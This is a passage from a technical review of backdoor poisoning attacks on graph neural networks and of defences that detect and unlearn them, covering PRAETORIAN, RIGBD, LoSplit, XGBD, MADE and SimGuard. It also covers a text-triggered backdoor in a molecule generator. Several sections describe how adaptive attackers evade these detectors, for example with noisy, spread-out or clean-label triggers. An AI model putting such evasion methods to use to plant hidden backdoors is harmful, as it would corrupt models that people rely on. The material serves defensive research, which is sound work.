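Across four attacks and four graphs, PRAETORIAN reduced the average ASR from 85% to 0.55%. The highest remaining ASR was 3.7%, for UGBA on PubMed. Average clean accuracy was 0.62 points below that of a model trained on a clean graph, and slightly above that of the undefended poisoned model. Under GTA on Cora, clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points, but the attack caused this loss, since the undefended model did about a point worse.

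PRAETORIAN found 94.6% of the poisoned nodes with a precision of 98.5%, and 91.2% of the trigger nodes with a precision of 98.6%. It did worst on PubMed, where it found 70% of SBA's trigger nodes and 76% of GTA's. Yang and colleagues explain that these triggers often split into disconnected nodes, only one of which was connected to the poisoned node.

The table shows why one score is not enough. It gives the ASR in per cent for five of the sixteen cases.

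| Attack and graph | No defence | Internal score only | External score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 93.7 | 96.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 92.3 | 0.02 | 92.7 | 0 |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 95.2 | 3.7 | 88.1 | 2.2 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 99.0 | 0.2 | 99.1 | 0.05 |
| UGBA, PubMed | 91.8 | 54.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

GTA's triggers can be detected by their individual influence and DPGBA's by their internal pattern. Detecting UGBA's triggers requires a different score on each graph, so the same attack can leave different traces on different graphs.

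PRAETORIAN hides the nodes one at a time, so its scores take much longer to compute than RIGBD's. Computing them took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv. Yang and colleagues also warn that clean nodes with unusual influence, such as hubs with many connections, could cause false alarms.

### Is the condition really necessary?

Yang and colleagues describe strong influence as a necessary condition for a backdoor and offer a proof that a trigger cannot hide from both of their measures. The proof divides the trigger's total effect on a node's output, $\Delta$, into the effects of its parts acting alone and the extra effects of parts acting together:

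$$\Delta = EI + IC.$$

Suppose a trigger has two nodes. Each raises the target class's score by 1 on its own, and together they raise it by 5. The individual effects add up to $EI=2$, and the interaction adds the remaining $IC=3$. If the total effect has a magnitude of at least $\Theta$, then $EI$ or $IC$ must have a magnitude of at least $\Theta/2$, because two smaller effects couldn't add up to $\Theta$.

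The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about detection needs several further premises.

**An effective trigger is assumed to have a large effect.** This assumption is reasonable when the trigger must overturn a confident prediction, but weaker for a node whose prediction is already uncertain. It may also fail on the training data in a clean-label attack, because the poisoned node's own features already support the target class.

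The theorem gives no reason to expect a trigger to have more influence than an important honest node. The division into $EI$ and $IC$ applies to any group of nodes, including honest neighbours. GNNs work because neighbours influence predictions, so a large influence is not suspicious in itself.

The external score measures individual influence, $EI$, but can miss it completely when trigger nodes are redundant. Suppose either of two trigger nodes raises the target score by 5 on its own, but both together still raise it by only 5. Then $EI=10$ and $IC=-5$. Hiding one node doesn't change the target score, because the other keeps the backdoor active, so the external score is zero even though $EI$ is large. Single-edge deletion has the same weakness when there are two trigger edges. This weakness may explain why the external score alone missed DPGBA on OGB-arxiv.

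The internal score $IC$ measures how well the surrounding graph predicts a node's features, not how nodes combine to change a prediction. Trigger nodes with random features could jointly change a prediction even though their features are hard to predict. Clean nodes in a very uniform part of the graph could have easily predicted features without having any unusual influence.

The theorem applies to the whole trigger, but PRAETORIAN scores individual nodes, so detection requires each node's share of the effect to be large enough to detect. If the nodes contribute equally to an individual effect of $\Theta/2$, each contributes $\Theta/6$ in a three-node trigger but only $\Theta/80$ in a forty-node one.

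Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are proxies, since calculating $EI$ and $IC$ exactly would require testing every subset of a trigger. The theorem is a good reason to look for both kinds of trace, but the evidence that PRAETORIAN finds them comes from the experiments.

### Attackers who adapt to PRAETORIAN

The most effective evasion in Yang and colleagues' tests was a one-node, clean-label version of DPGBA. A single node has no internal pattern, and correct labels reduce its visible influence on the training data. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the triggers. It reduced the ASR from 53.7% to 18.1%, which was still the highest ASR under the defence for any one-node or larger clean-label attack in these tests. Part of that 18.1% may not depend on the backdoor, because DPGBA's triggers can also fool a model trained on clean data.

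Poisoning more nodes made this attack easier to detect. With 160 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found 90% of the triggers and the ASR was zero. The clean-label version of UGBA is stronger when no defence is used, but PRAETORIAN reduced its ASR to 6.8% even with only ten poisoned nodes.

In another test, the attacker knew PRAETORIAN's full design and trained DPGBA against it. PRAETORIAN still cut the ASR from 98% to zero. Two of the three nodes in each trigger initially escaped detection, but the third exposed the group when the scores spread along the edges. But clean accuracy was only 68% after the defence, so an attacker who wanted to damage the model would have partly succeeded. PRAETORIAN also stopped an attack that used weak triggers in training and full-strength ones at test time, and it reduced the ASR of attacks with several target classes to 2.2% or less.

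The attack that evaded detection added strong random noise to the trigger features, which made them hard to predict, and spread its influence over many nodes. On Cora, it needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers to reach an ASR of 80%, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten points. Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between a weak backdoor and a noticeable loss of accuracy.

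The results on PubMed weaken that conclusion. The same attack reached 80% there with 640 poisoned nodes or with triggers of about 50 nodes, and the average loss of accuracy was as low as two points, which a defender might not notice. Triggers of 50 nodes would still be easy to spot by counting edges, because the attack joins every trigger node to the poisoned node and the average PubMed node has only four or five neighbours. Poisoning 640 nodes with smaller triggers would be less obvious, but the attacker would have to control the labels of about 4% of the training graph.

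## Detection from training loss and from explanations

RIGBD's edge deletion cannot remove a feature trigger. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that attacks that add nodes had an ASR below 15% under RIGBD, but the feature trigger SPEAR kept an ASR above 60%, and above 89% on most datasets. Deleting edges changed the predictions for SPEAR's poisoned nodes no more than those for clean nodes.

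How quickly a model learns each node's listed label is a signal that doesn't depend on edges. Any effective trigger gives the model an easy way to predict that label, so the loss on poisoned nodes might fall earlier in training than the loss on clean ones.

### Early learning on images

Researchers first observed this in images. A network needs far fewer passes through the data to learn that one particular patch always goes with the label "cat" than to learn what cats have in common. By the time of *XGBD* (2023), a detector for whole graphs, defenders in computer vision and language processing were already picking out poisoned samples by their low loss.

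Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), an image defence from 2021, makes the difference easier to see by changing the loss $\ell$ of each sample to

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a level the defender chooses. Training lowers a sample's loss while it is above $\gamma$ and raises it again once it is below. Most clean samples therefore hover around $\gamma$, while poisoned ones tend to fall so quickly that they drop well below it. The defender treats the samples with the lowest loss as suspects.

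Clean samples also differ in difficulty, so a single ranking by loss can confuse easy classes with poisoned ones. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) divides the images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, into a clean pool and a suspect pool, and repeats the division in every epoch (one pass through the training data). It first compares losses within each class, then across all classes. A separate step handles clean images that are hard to learn, which loss alone may leave in the suspect pool.

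### Does the pattern carry over to graphs?

Yu and colleagues, who developed DShield, doubt that the loss of poisoned samples falls rapidly when a model is trained on graphs. They call this a strong assumption borrowed from images, and give it as one reason why earlier defences fail on graphs.

*LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned nodes converge early under both structural and feature-based attacks. But the early convergence gradually spreads to nearby clean nodes of the same class, until their losses overlap with those of the poisoned nodes. The paper calls this class-wide loss drift.

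Message passing explains much of this, since the trigger's features also reach the poisoned node's clean neighbours. If a neighbour belongs to the target class, the trigger makes its label easier to predict, so its loss falls along with the poisoned node's. The nodes also share one set of weights, so a change that raises the target class's score for poisoned nodes will probably raise it for clean nodes with similar representations.

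The two groups disagree less than they seem to. A defender who ranks nodes by loss may find nothing at an arbitrary epoch, as Yu and colleagues would expect, but may find a clear gap between poisoned and clean nodes at the right one. Yu and colleagues' doubt is better justified for clean-label attacks, where a poisoned node's loss may fall early for the same reason an easy clean node's does.

### Reverse cross-entropy

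LoSplit trains a GNN on the poisoned graph for a limited number of epochs and records the loss of every labelled node. It replaces the usual cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy. If $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ and $q_c$ is 1 for the listed label $y$ and 0 for every other class, the two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_c q_c\ln p_c=-\ln p_y,\qquad \ell_{\text{RCE}}=-\sum_c p_c\ln q_c .$$

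The second expression contains $\ln 0$, which is infinite, so the usual definition replaces it with a fixed negative number $-A$. The label itself contributes nothing because $\ln 1=0$, and the other classes share a total probability of $1-p_y$. The loss is therefore

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}}=A(1-p_y).$$

This formula may explain why the gap between poisoned and clean nodes widens. Training pushes the model's raw score for the listed label with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope, which is $1-p_y$ for cross-entropy and $A\,p_y(1-p_y)$ for reverse cross-entropy. Suppose that early in training the model gives a poisoned node's label a probability of 0.5 and a clean node's label 0.1. Cross-entropy pushes the clean node's score harder, by 0.9 against 0.5, which helps narrow the gap. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the poisoned node's score harder, by $0.25A$ against $0.09A$, which widens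 it. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, reverse cross-entropy also made poisoned nodes easier to distinguish.

Reverse cross-entropy also has an upper limit, $A$, while cross-entropy is unbounded. With reverse cross-entropy, a few very difficult clean nodes therefore can't widen the range of losses so much that the differences among the other nodes become negligible.

The disadvantage is a slow start when there are many classes. On OGB-arxiv, with 40 classes, an untrained model gives each label a probability of about 0.025, so the push is only about $0.024A$. This may be one reason the number of early epochs and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, both matter. Jin and colleagues got the best results with moderate values of each.

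### Finding the class, the epoch and the nodes

Clean nodes of the same class tend to have similar losses early in training. In the target class, however, the losses split into smaller groups, some of which contain mainly poisoned nodes. A class whose losses split this way is therefore the likely target.

LoSplit then rescales the losses within each epoch and selects the epoch at which the groups are furthest apart. The groups are harder to separate too early in training, when the model has learned neither the trigger nor the class, and too late, when the clean nodes' losses have also fallen.

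To divide the losses at that epoch, LoSplit uses a Gaussian mixture model. The model treats the losses as a blend of bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the nodes, and estimates these quantities from the data. With two curves, the probability that a node with loss $\ell$ belongs to the low-loss curve is

$$P(\text{low}\mid \ell)=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2)},$$

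where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the centres, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the widths, and $\mathcal N$ is the height of a bell curve at $\ell$.

An invented example shows how much the epoch matters. Suppose the target class has 40 poisoned nodes, whose rescaled losses have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and 60 clean nodes, whose losses have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A node with a loss of 0.25 then has a 99.7% probability of being poisoned. A few epochs later, drift may have lowered the clean mean to 0.3. If nothing else has changed, a node with the same loss now has only a 48% probability of being poisoned, which is little more than the 40% the defender would assume without knowing its loss.

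Unlike DShield, this method might still work in a small target class where poisoned nodes outnumber clean ones, because it can recognise the poisoned group by its lower loss instead of its size. This is an inference from the design, and it assumes that the model still learns poisoned nodes faster when they are the majority.

### What LoSplit achieves

Jin and colleagues show that poisoned nodes separate from clean ones under the GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR attacks. The SPEAR result matters most because SPEAR defeats RIGBD. They report that LoSplit outperforms RIGBD overall and greatly lowers the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. These results also depend on a step after detection, in which LoSplit gives the flagged nodes random labels and trains the model to forget the attacker's label. Removing the reverse cross-entropy, the choice of epoch or this last step weakened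 the defence considerably.

On graphs with no attack, LoSplit had almost the same accuracy as an undefended GCN and a false alarm rate close to zero. A two-part mixture model, like k-means, divides even a clean class, so the low rate suggests that LoSplit's earlier steps mostly prevent it from acting on such a division.

All four attacks change labels, so the results provide little evidence about clean-label poisoning. An attacker might also make the model learn the trigger more slowly by weakening it during training and using a stronger version at test time. PRAETORIAN, which measures influence, stopped such an attack, but this is not evidence that a loss-based detector would also work.

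### Loss on datasets of whole graphs

When the suspected samples are whole graphs, drift from one sample to its neighbours can't occur, so one might expect the image method to work well.

In *MADE*, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) tested this on four datasets of molecules and proteins. They poisoned 10% of the graphs with GTA, selected suspects by loss as ABL does, and counted how many suspects were poisoned. The second row gives the results for their method, MADE, which combines loss with homophily.

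| Share of suspects that were poisoned | AIDS | PROTEINS | PROTEINS_full | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 34.0% | 90.0% | 10.1% | 92.9% |
| MADE | 82.0% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 93.8% |

On PROTEINS_full, ABL did no better than choosing graphs at random, which would also give about 10%. Lin and colleagues explain such failures by showing that the losses of poisoned and clean graphs fall at similar speeds during the first ten epochs. But they show this on PROTEINS, where selection by loss worked well, so the explanation is incomplete. The table is still good evidence that loss alone is unreliable.

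To improve detection, MADE first computes the average cosine similarity across each graph's edges. On AIDS, the average was 0.98 for clean graphs and 0.85 for poisoned ones, and the gap was similar on the other datasets. MADE flags graphs more than one standard deviation from the dataset's mean. If it flags too few, it adds the graphs with the lowest ordinary cross-entropy after brief training. It drops ABL's sign function, which can prevent graph models from converging.

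The standard deviation works as a cutoff partly because the triggers increase it. Based on the published averages for AIDS, poisoning 10% of the graphs raises it from 0.02 to about 0.05. This puts the cutoff near 0.92, which is three of the clean graphs' standard deviations below their average. Without triggers, the cutoff would rise to 0.96 and would flag roughly one clean graph in six if the scores were normally distributed. The tests used only GTA. A trigger as similar to its neighbours as UGBA's would presumably change the average much less.

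### XGBD: loss on the part that matters

A poisoned graph and an easy clean graph can have the same low loss for different reasons. *XGBD* tries to separate them by finding which part of each graph produces the prediction. The defender trains a helper model on the suspect dataset, uses an explanation method to extract the subgraph that contributes most to each prediction, and measures the model's loss on that subgraph alone.

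Suppose the helper model gives the listed label a probability of 0.9 for both whole graphs, so each has a loss of 0.11. In the poisoned graph, the explanation method extracts the trigger, and the model gives the label a probability of 0.95 from that subgraph alone, a loss of 0.05. The clean graph's prediction depends on evidence from many places, so the model gives the label a probability of only 0.6 from its subgraph, and the resulting loss of 0.51 is clearly higher than the poisoned subgraph's.

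Detection from explanations depends on the explanation method extracting the trigger. Jane Downer, Ren Wang and Binghui Wang tested this in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* with GNNExplainer, the best-known method. GNNExplainer assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every node and edge, then adjusts the weights step by step to keep as little of the graph as possible while preserving the model's prediction. In one molecule, it kept all six edges of the trigger. In a protein, it mixed trigger nodes with ordinary ones, and in a citation graph, it kept the trigger's nodes but lost most of its edges. Two other explanation methods were similarly inconsistent.

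### Seven measurements from one explanation

Downer and colleagues therefore also use information that GNNExplainer produces on the way to its answer. They compute seven metrics for each graph:

| Metric | What it measures | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | the highest class probability on the extracted subgraph | higher |
| Explainability score | how much more the prediction depends on the subgraph than on the rest | higher |
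| Connectivity | how many pairs of nodes in the subgraph share an edge | higher |
| Node degree variance | how unevenly edges are spread over the whole graph | higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | the same within the subgraph | higher |
| Elbow | the step at which the explainer's loss falls most | earlier |
| Curvature | how far that loss has fallen by the elbow | higher |

For the explainability score, let $p$ be the model's class probabilities for the whole graph, $p^S$ those for the subgraph, $p^C$ those for the graph without it, and $y$ the label. With $d$ as the distance between two vectors, the score is

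$$ES=\big|d(p,y)-d(p^C,y)\big|-\big|d(p,y)-d(p^S,y)\big| .$$

If removing the subgraph moves the prediction 0.8 further from the label, while keeping only the subgraph moves it by 0.1, the score is 0.7. A trigger should produce a high score because it is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

The last two metrics apply the early-learning idea to the explainer instead of the classifier. A strong trigger is easy to find, so the explainer's loss should drop early and steeply, but this pattern reversed with small triggers. Both metrics therefore use the number of standard deviations between a graph's value and the clean average, instead of the raw value.

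The defender sets a threshold for each metric from a set of graphs known to be clean, normally 50. The threshold is the 75th percentile for metrics that triggers should raise and the 25th for those they should lower, so a clean graph has about a one-in-four chance of crossing any one threshold. Downer and colleagues recommend flagging a graph when at least two of the seven metrics cross their thresholds. If the metrics were independent, 56% of clean graphs would cross at least two and 24% at least three. The metrics are related, so the real figures differ, but the calculation shows how easily clean graphs can cross the thresholds.

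### How well explanation-based detection scores

The tests covered six datasets and six attacks, with triggers in 20% of the training graphs. SBA and the clean-label attack use random subgraphs. Motif-Backdoor uses small patterns that occur naturally in graphs, TRAP makes separate changes to each graph, and LIN places its trigger on unimportant nodes. The sixth attack was designed to add edges that GNNExplainer overlooks.

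Scores are given as F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of poisoned graphs flagged, $FP$ the number of clean graphs flagged and $FN$ the number of poisoned graphs missed. The table shows averages for XGBD, for the explainability score alone and for the rule of two metrics. The last column is an estimate of what a defender would score by flagging every graph.

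| Attack | XGBD | Explainability score alone | Two of seven metrics | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.79 | about 0.64 |
| Clean-label random | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.78 | about 0.94 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | about 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.74 |
| LIN | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.80 | about 0.67 |
| Designed to evade | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.72 | about 0.63 |

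The estimate comes from the paper's accuracy figures. Almost no graphs are flagged when all seven metrics are required, so accuracy at that setting is roughly the share of clean graphs in the test set. It was 42–55% for five of the attacks and 13% for the clean-label attack, but it would have been about 80% if a fifth of the graphs carried a trigger. Poisoned graphs must therefore have made up about half of most test sets and almost nine-tenths of the clean-label ones.

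The combined detector is clearly better than flagging every graph against the random attack, LIN and the attack designed to evade the detector. It is only slightly better on TRAP and no better on Motif-Backdoor. On clean-label attacks, it scores 0.78, well below the 0.94 from flagging every graph. Consistent with this, F1 on clean-label attacks rose to 0.93 with the loosest thresholds the paper tested, which would flag nearly every graph.

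Precision would also be lower in practice. For the random attack, the best average accuracy was 81%. If the detector misclassified 19% of clean graphs and 19% of poisoned ones, and 5% of the graphs carried a trigger, about 18% of the flagged graphs would be poisoned.

The comparison with XGBD is more convincing because all the methods were tested against the same attacks. The paper reports 34 wins in 36 combinations of attack and dataset, but lists results for only 34 combinations. The number of required metrics was also chosen after the tests, based on which number scored best. When two metrics are always required, the combined detector still beats both older methods in 30 of the 34 combinations. XGBD did worst against Motif-Backdoor, whose triggers have only three or four nodes.

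These explanation methods date from 2023 and 2024. The tests don't include GTA because the researchers had trouble with its code. The results are best read as early evidence that combining several weak signs of a trigger works better than relying on one.

### What an explanation costs

Both approaches require a model trained on the poisoned data. This model may learn the backdoor, so the defender can use it to find suspicious data but shouldn't deploy it. LoSplit limits the computation because it needs only the early epochs of training. A detector based on explanations needs a model that has learned the trigger well enough for the explainer to find it.

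GNNExplainer also optimises a new set of weights for every graph. At 100 steps per graph, explaining the 2,000 molecules in the AIDS dataset takes 200,000 passes through the model, as many as training on all of them for 100 epochs. Downer and colleagues trained their classifiers for 150 to 600 epochs, so the explanations add a substantial but manageable amount of computation for small graphs. They ran all their experiments on a laptop. Computing the seven metrics afterwards takes almost no time.

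The choice of explainer also affects the result. PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer, the two alternatives tested, supply only five of the seven metrics. Their best F1 scores against the random attack were 0.83 and 0.77, compared with 0.91 for GNNExplainer. Using 20 clean graphs instead of 50 lowered the average F1 for the random attack with two metrics only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76.

### Counting phrases and subgraphs

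Some datasets pair each graph with a text, such as a molecule with a written description. A generative model trained on these pairs can produce a new molecule from a description. *BadGraph* (Ye, Chen and Dai, 2025) studies a backdoor in such a model. The trigger is a word or phrase in the text, and the attacker's target is a subgraph instead of a class. This subgraph appears in the generated molecule whenever the prompt contains the trigger.

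On four datasets, the attack had to poison just under 10% of the pairs to succeed half the time, and 24% to succeed more than 80% of the time. With ordinary prompts, most measures of molecule quality changed by less than 5%, so testing the model's normal output would probably miss the backdoor.

Poisoning on this scale leaves a trace that a defender can count without training a model or running an explainer. In the poisoned data, one phrase and one subgraph appear together far more often than they would by chance. For each phrase $t$ and subgraph $g$, the defender can compute

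$$\text{lift}(t,g)=\frac{P(g\mid t)}{P(g)},$$

the share of molecules containing $g$ among those described with $t$, divided by its share in the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are poisoned. The phrase occurs only in those 1,000 descriptions, and the subgraph occurs in all of their molecules and in 200 others. The lift is $1/0.12\approx 8.3$, and 83% of the molecules with that subgraph have the same phrase in their description.

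Honest descriptions produce the same pattern, because the words "carboxy group" should occur mainly with molecules that contain one. A chemist or a dictionary of chemical terms would have to separate phrases that name a structure from phrases unrelated to it. An attacker could make detection harder by choosing a phrase that sounds chemical, or a subgraph that is already common. If 4,500 of the other 9,000 molecules also contained the subgraph, the lift would fall to about 1.8.

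Testing every phrase against every possible subgraph would take too long, so the defender has to limit the search, for example to common molecular fragments. Ye and colleagues found that triggers work better at the start of a description and when they are moderately long, so the search can sensibly start with repeated opening phrases. The backdoor enters while the model learns to encode and generate graphs, after the stage that matches texts with graphs. A defender who has already completed the matching stage can therefore still clean the data before the remaining training.

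## What to do with the nodes that are flagged

Deleting every trigger from the training data does not fully protect a model. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every DPGBA trigger, the attack still succeeded on 34.72% of nodes in Cora, compared with 14.29% by chance. A defender therefore needs to choose how to treat flagged nodes as carefully as the detection method.

### Triggers that work on a clean model

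DPGBA's triggers imitate the usual neighbours of target-class nodes. A GNN trained on clean data correctly learns that a node with such neighbours probably belongs to that class. Attaching a trigger to a new node therefore makes the model misclassify it, even though the model never trained on poisoned data. This is an evasion attack, which fools a model trained on clean data by changing its input.

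*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* argues that backdoor attacks are always possible against a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions. In that model, the prediction for a node depends only on a weighted sum of the features around it. If an attacker can give an added node any features, they can choose ones that make the attacked node's sum equal to that of a clean node in the target class. The two nodes then get the same prediction whatever weights the model learns, so no change to training could separate them. However, the required features might be extreme enough for an outlier detector to flag.

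This part of the attack is evasion rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, because it doesn't depend on poisoned training data. DPGBA's attack success rate (ASR) on Cora was 97.7% without a defence, with roughly 63 points due to the backdoor and the rest to evasion. The distinction matters when judging a defence, because a method that cleans only the training graph could remove the whole backdoor and still leave an ASR of 35%.

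The chance rate of 14.29% may also be too high a baseline. With SimGuard, which removes triggers from both training and test graphs, Cora models assigned only 0.9–5.8% of the attacked nodes to the target class. DPGBA's triggers may therefore affect a clean model more than the comparison with chance suggests, although the two papers may have used different target classes.

### Deletion after an incomplete search

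Deletion does much worse when the search misses triggers. In the test where RIGBD found only 17.4% of the 565 nodes that DPGBA had poisoned on OGB-arxiv, it missed about 467. Deleting the triggers it had found and training normally left an ASR of about 80%.

Yang and colleagues found that deleting flagged nodes was inadequate even when detection was good. PRAETORIAN detects more than 90% of poisoned nodes and trigger nodes, but when they deleted the detected nodes and retrained normally, the average attack success rate (ASR) was still 66.07%, compared with 85% without a defence.

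Missed triggers cannot explain all of this. In six of the sixteen combinations of attack and graph, the search found every poisoned node and every trigger node. Even if deletion had no effect in the other ten, the average ASR in these six would have to be about 44% to produce the published figure. Either many of these triggers also fool clean models, or the deletion test removed less than its description implies. Deletion can work against some attacks. In the same experiments, OD reduced the ASR of GTA and UGBA on Flickr to zero by deleting outliers from the training graph only.

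If the defender deletes flagged data, a false alarm removes one clean example, or only its label or some of its edges. This loss is small in a graph with thousands of nodes. It matters more in graph classification, where datasets are small. ENZYMES, a standard set of protein structures, contains only 600 graphs.

### Training against the target class

RIGBD keeps the flagged nodes and uses them as counterexamples. It trains a new GNN from random weights to minimise

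$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal V_S}\ln p_i\;+\sum_{j\in\mathcal V_F}\ell_j,$$

where $\mathcal V_S$ is the set of flagged nodes, $\mathcal V_F$ the set of other labelled nodes, $p_i$ the probability the model gives to the target class for node $i$, and $\ell_j$ the usual loss on node $j$. The second sum is ordinary training. The first falls as the model becomes less confident in the target class for nodes that carry a trigger.

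With the same 17.4% of poisoned nodes, deletion left an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%, while this loss reduced it to 1.86%. In another test, on PubMed, RIGBD found 66% of the 240 poisoned nodes and the ASR was 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues say that the search finds the most effective triggers first, and that countering these also counters the weaker ones. This is doubtful for the 17.4% test, which used only two rounds and deleted each edge with 10% probability. Which nodes it flagged probably depended mostly on which trigger edges it happened to delete.

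The loss function offers another possible explanation. If the model gives the target class a probability $p$, a missed poisoned node pushes that class's raw score up with strength $1-p$, which fades as the model learns the false label. A flagged node pushes the score down, also with strength $1-p$, but this grows as its own $p$ falls. Suppose the 98 flagged nodes have reached a $p$ near 0 and the 467 missed nodes a $p$ of 0.79. The two groups then push about equally hard, since $467\times0.21\approx98$, and if the missed nodes' $p$ rises further, the flagged nodes push harder. This works only if the model can distinguish the two groups, perhaps by the nodes' own features. If they looked identical, they would share the same $p$, and the larger group would push harder.

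Another test on OGB-arxiv measured the effects of the search and the response separately, using DPGBA triggers with two edges to each poisoned node. When the defender deleted the flagged nodes, RIGBD's random search gave an attack success rate (ASR) almost 40% lower than testing one edge at a time. The ASR came close to zero only when the defender combined random search with the new loss.

### Other forms of unlearning

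PRAETORIAN uses the same penalty but applies it to more nodes. Let $G$ be the poisoned graph, $G_F$ the graph without the flagged nodes, $\mathcal V_F$ the labelled nodes that remain, and $\mathcal V_T$ the flagged trigger nodes. For one target class, the loss is

$$\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal V_F}\ell\big(f(G_F,v_i),y_i\big)\;-\sum_{v_j\in\mathcal V_S\cup\mathcal V_T}\ell\big(f(G,v_j),y_t\big).$$

Since $-\ell$ equals $\ln p$ here, each flagged node contributes the same penalty as in RIGBD. Unlike in RIGBD, the model learns from the clean nodes on a graph without the detected triggers, and it also learns not to assign the target class to the trigger nodes themselves. This reduced the average ASR to 0.55%. Applying the penalty only to poisoned nodes worked better than deletion but less well than the full loss.

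Tests with only one of PRAETORIAN's two scores show what happens when few poisoned nodes are found. On PubMed, the internal score flagged 15.5% of the nodes poisoned by GTA, and the ASR was 1.7%. It flagged slightly more of the nodes poisoned by UGBA, 19%, but the ASR was 54.4%. Average precision in the UGBA test was exactly 60%, which would fit three runs with no false alarms and two that flagged nothing. The penalty can work with a few flagged examples, but it has no effect on the backdoor in a run that flags none.

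DShield adds a logarithmic penalty for suspicious nodes, while CoGBD weights its penalty by how suspicious each node is. LoSplit gives flagged nodes random labels and then uses gradient ascent, which changes the model's weights to increase the loss on the attacker's label.

Random labels alone would not be enough. Suppose there are 100 poisoned nodes and seven classes, and the defender randomly relabels 90 of the nodes. Each class receives about 13 of them, but the target class also keeps the ten nodes that the search missed. With about 23% of the nodes, it is still the most common label among those with a trigger, so gradient ascent has to remove the remaining association between the trigger and the target class.

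### When the flagged nodes are honest

A false alarm does more harm under these penalties than under deletion. If the flagged node belongs to the target class, the model trains against a correct label. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing $p$ long after the prediction has changed. Reducing $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001, for example, lowers the loss by another 2.3.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* reports an extreme case from its test of RIGBD against DPGBA on Cora. RIGBD flagged all ten poisoned nodes, but it flagged about 550 nodes in total, a precision of 1.82%. The ASR was zero, but clean accuracy was only 1.85%. With the exact list of poisoned nodes, RIGBD reached 80.4% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. RIGBD's stopping rule should not normally flag so many nodes, so the test may not reproduce the method faithfully. It still shows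 that a model can have a very low ASR while classifying almost no clean nodes correctly.

Clean-label attacks create a similar problem even when the search makes no mistakes, because every poisoned node has its correct label. In Yang and colleagues' one-node clean-label tests on Cora, PRAETORIAN lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.6 points, which happened with 80 poisoned nodes. With ten, accuracy rose slightly. The penalty is therefore usable against these attacks, although part of what the model learns from it is wrong.

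### Recovering the right class

A low ASR means only that triggered nodes no longer receive the target class. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* argues that a defence should also restore the prediction each node would have had without the attack. It calls the share of nodes for which this happens the defence recovery rate (DRR). (The printed formula counts any node that avoids the target class both before and after, which contradicts this definition. The reported results fit the definition better.)

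The paper predicts a low recovery rate for RIGBD's loss. Lowering the target class's probability raises the other classes' raw scores, but the loss contains no information about which of them is right. If the trigger completely determines the prediction and the other classes are equally likely to replace the target, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{DRR}]=\frac{1-\rho}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ the share of nodes that the model already assigned to the target class before the attack. With seven classes, the rate can be at most 16.7%.

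The table compares this limit with the measured recovery rates. The testers gave RIGBD the exact list of poisoned nodes, so errors in its search do not affect its results.

| Graph | Limit from formula | RIGBD: GTA / UGBA / DPGBA | SimGuard: GTA / UGBA / DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 16.7% | 15.9 / 15.9 / 24.7% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| PubMed | 50.0% | 40.7 / 79.5 / 32.6% | 99.9 / 98.9 / 98.3% |
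| OGB-arxiv | 2.6% | 36.5 / 2.2 / 48.6% | 97.2 / 99.0 / 95.1% |

Several measured rates are far above the supposed limit, so its assumptions do not generally hold. The paper's own derivation explains why, since each remaining class gains in proportion to its current probability and the runner-up therefore gains most. If a node's own features make its true class the runner-up, the model can still predict it correctly. Even so, RIGBD's rates are much lower than SimGuard's, which is good evidence that a model that avoids the target class often predicts another wrong class.

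How much this matters depends on the number of classes. A fraud detector that sorts accounts into fraudulent and legitimate, for example, would correct its mistake as soon as it stopped giving the attacker's answer, because only one other answer is possible.

### A detector for new nodes

SimGuard has high recovery rates because it removes triggers from the test graph before the model makes a prediction. Removing them also protects against triggers that would fool a clean model. SimGuard uses the trigger nodes flagged in the training graph as examples to train a small detector, so it doesn't have to repeat the computationally intensive search whenever new nodes arrive.

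To train the detector, SimGuard reuses the probably clean nodes from its search, which make up 10% of the total. In each epoch, it samples as many of these as there are flagged triggers. A contrastive loss moves the clean nodes' representations closer to each other, does the same for the triggers, and pushes the two groups apart. A small neural network then learns to classify each representation as clean or trigger.

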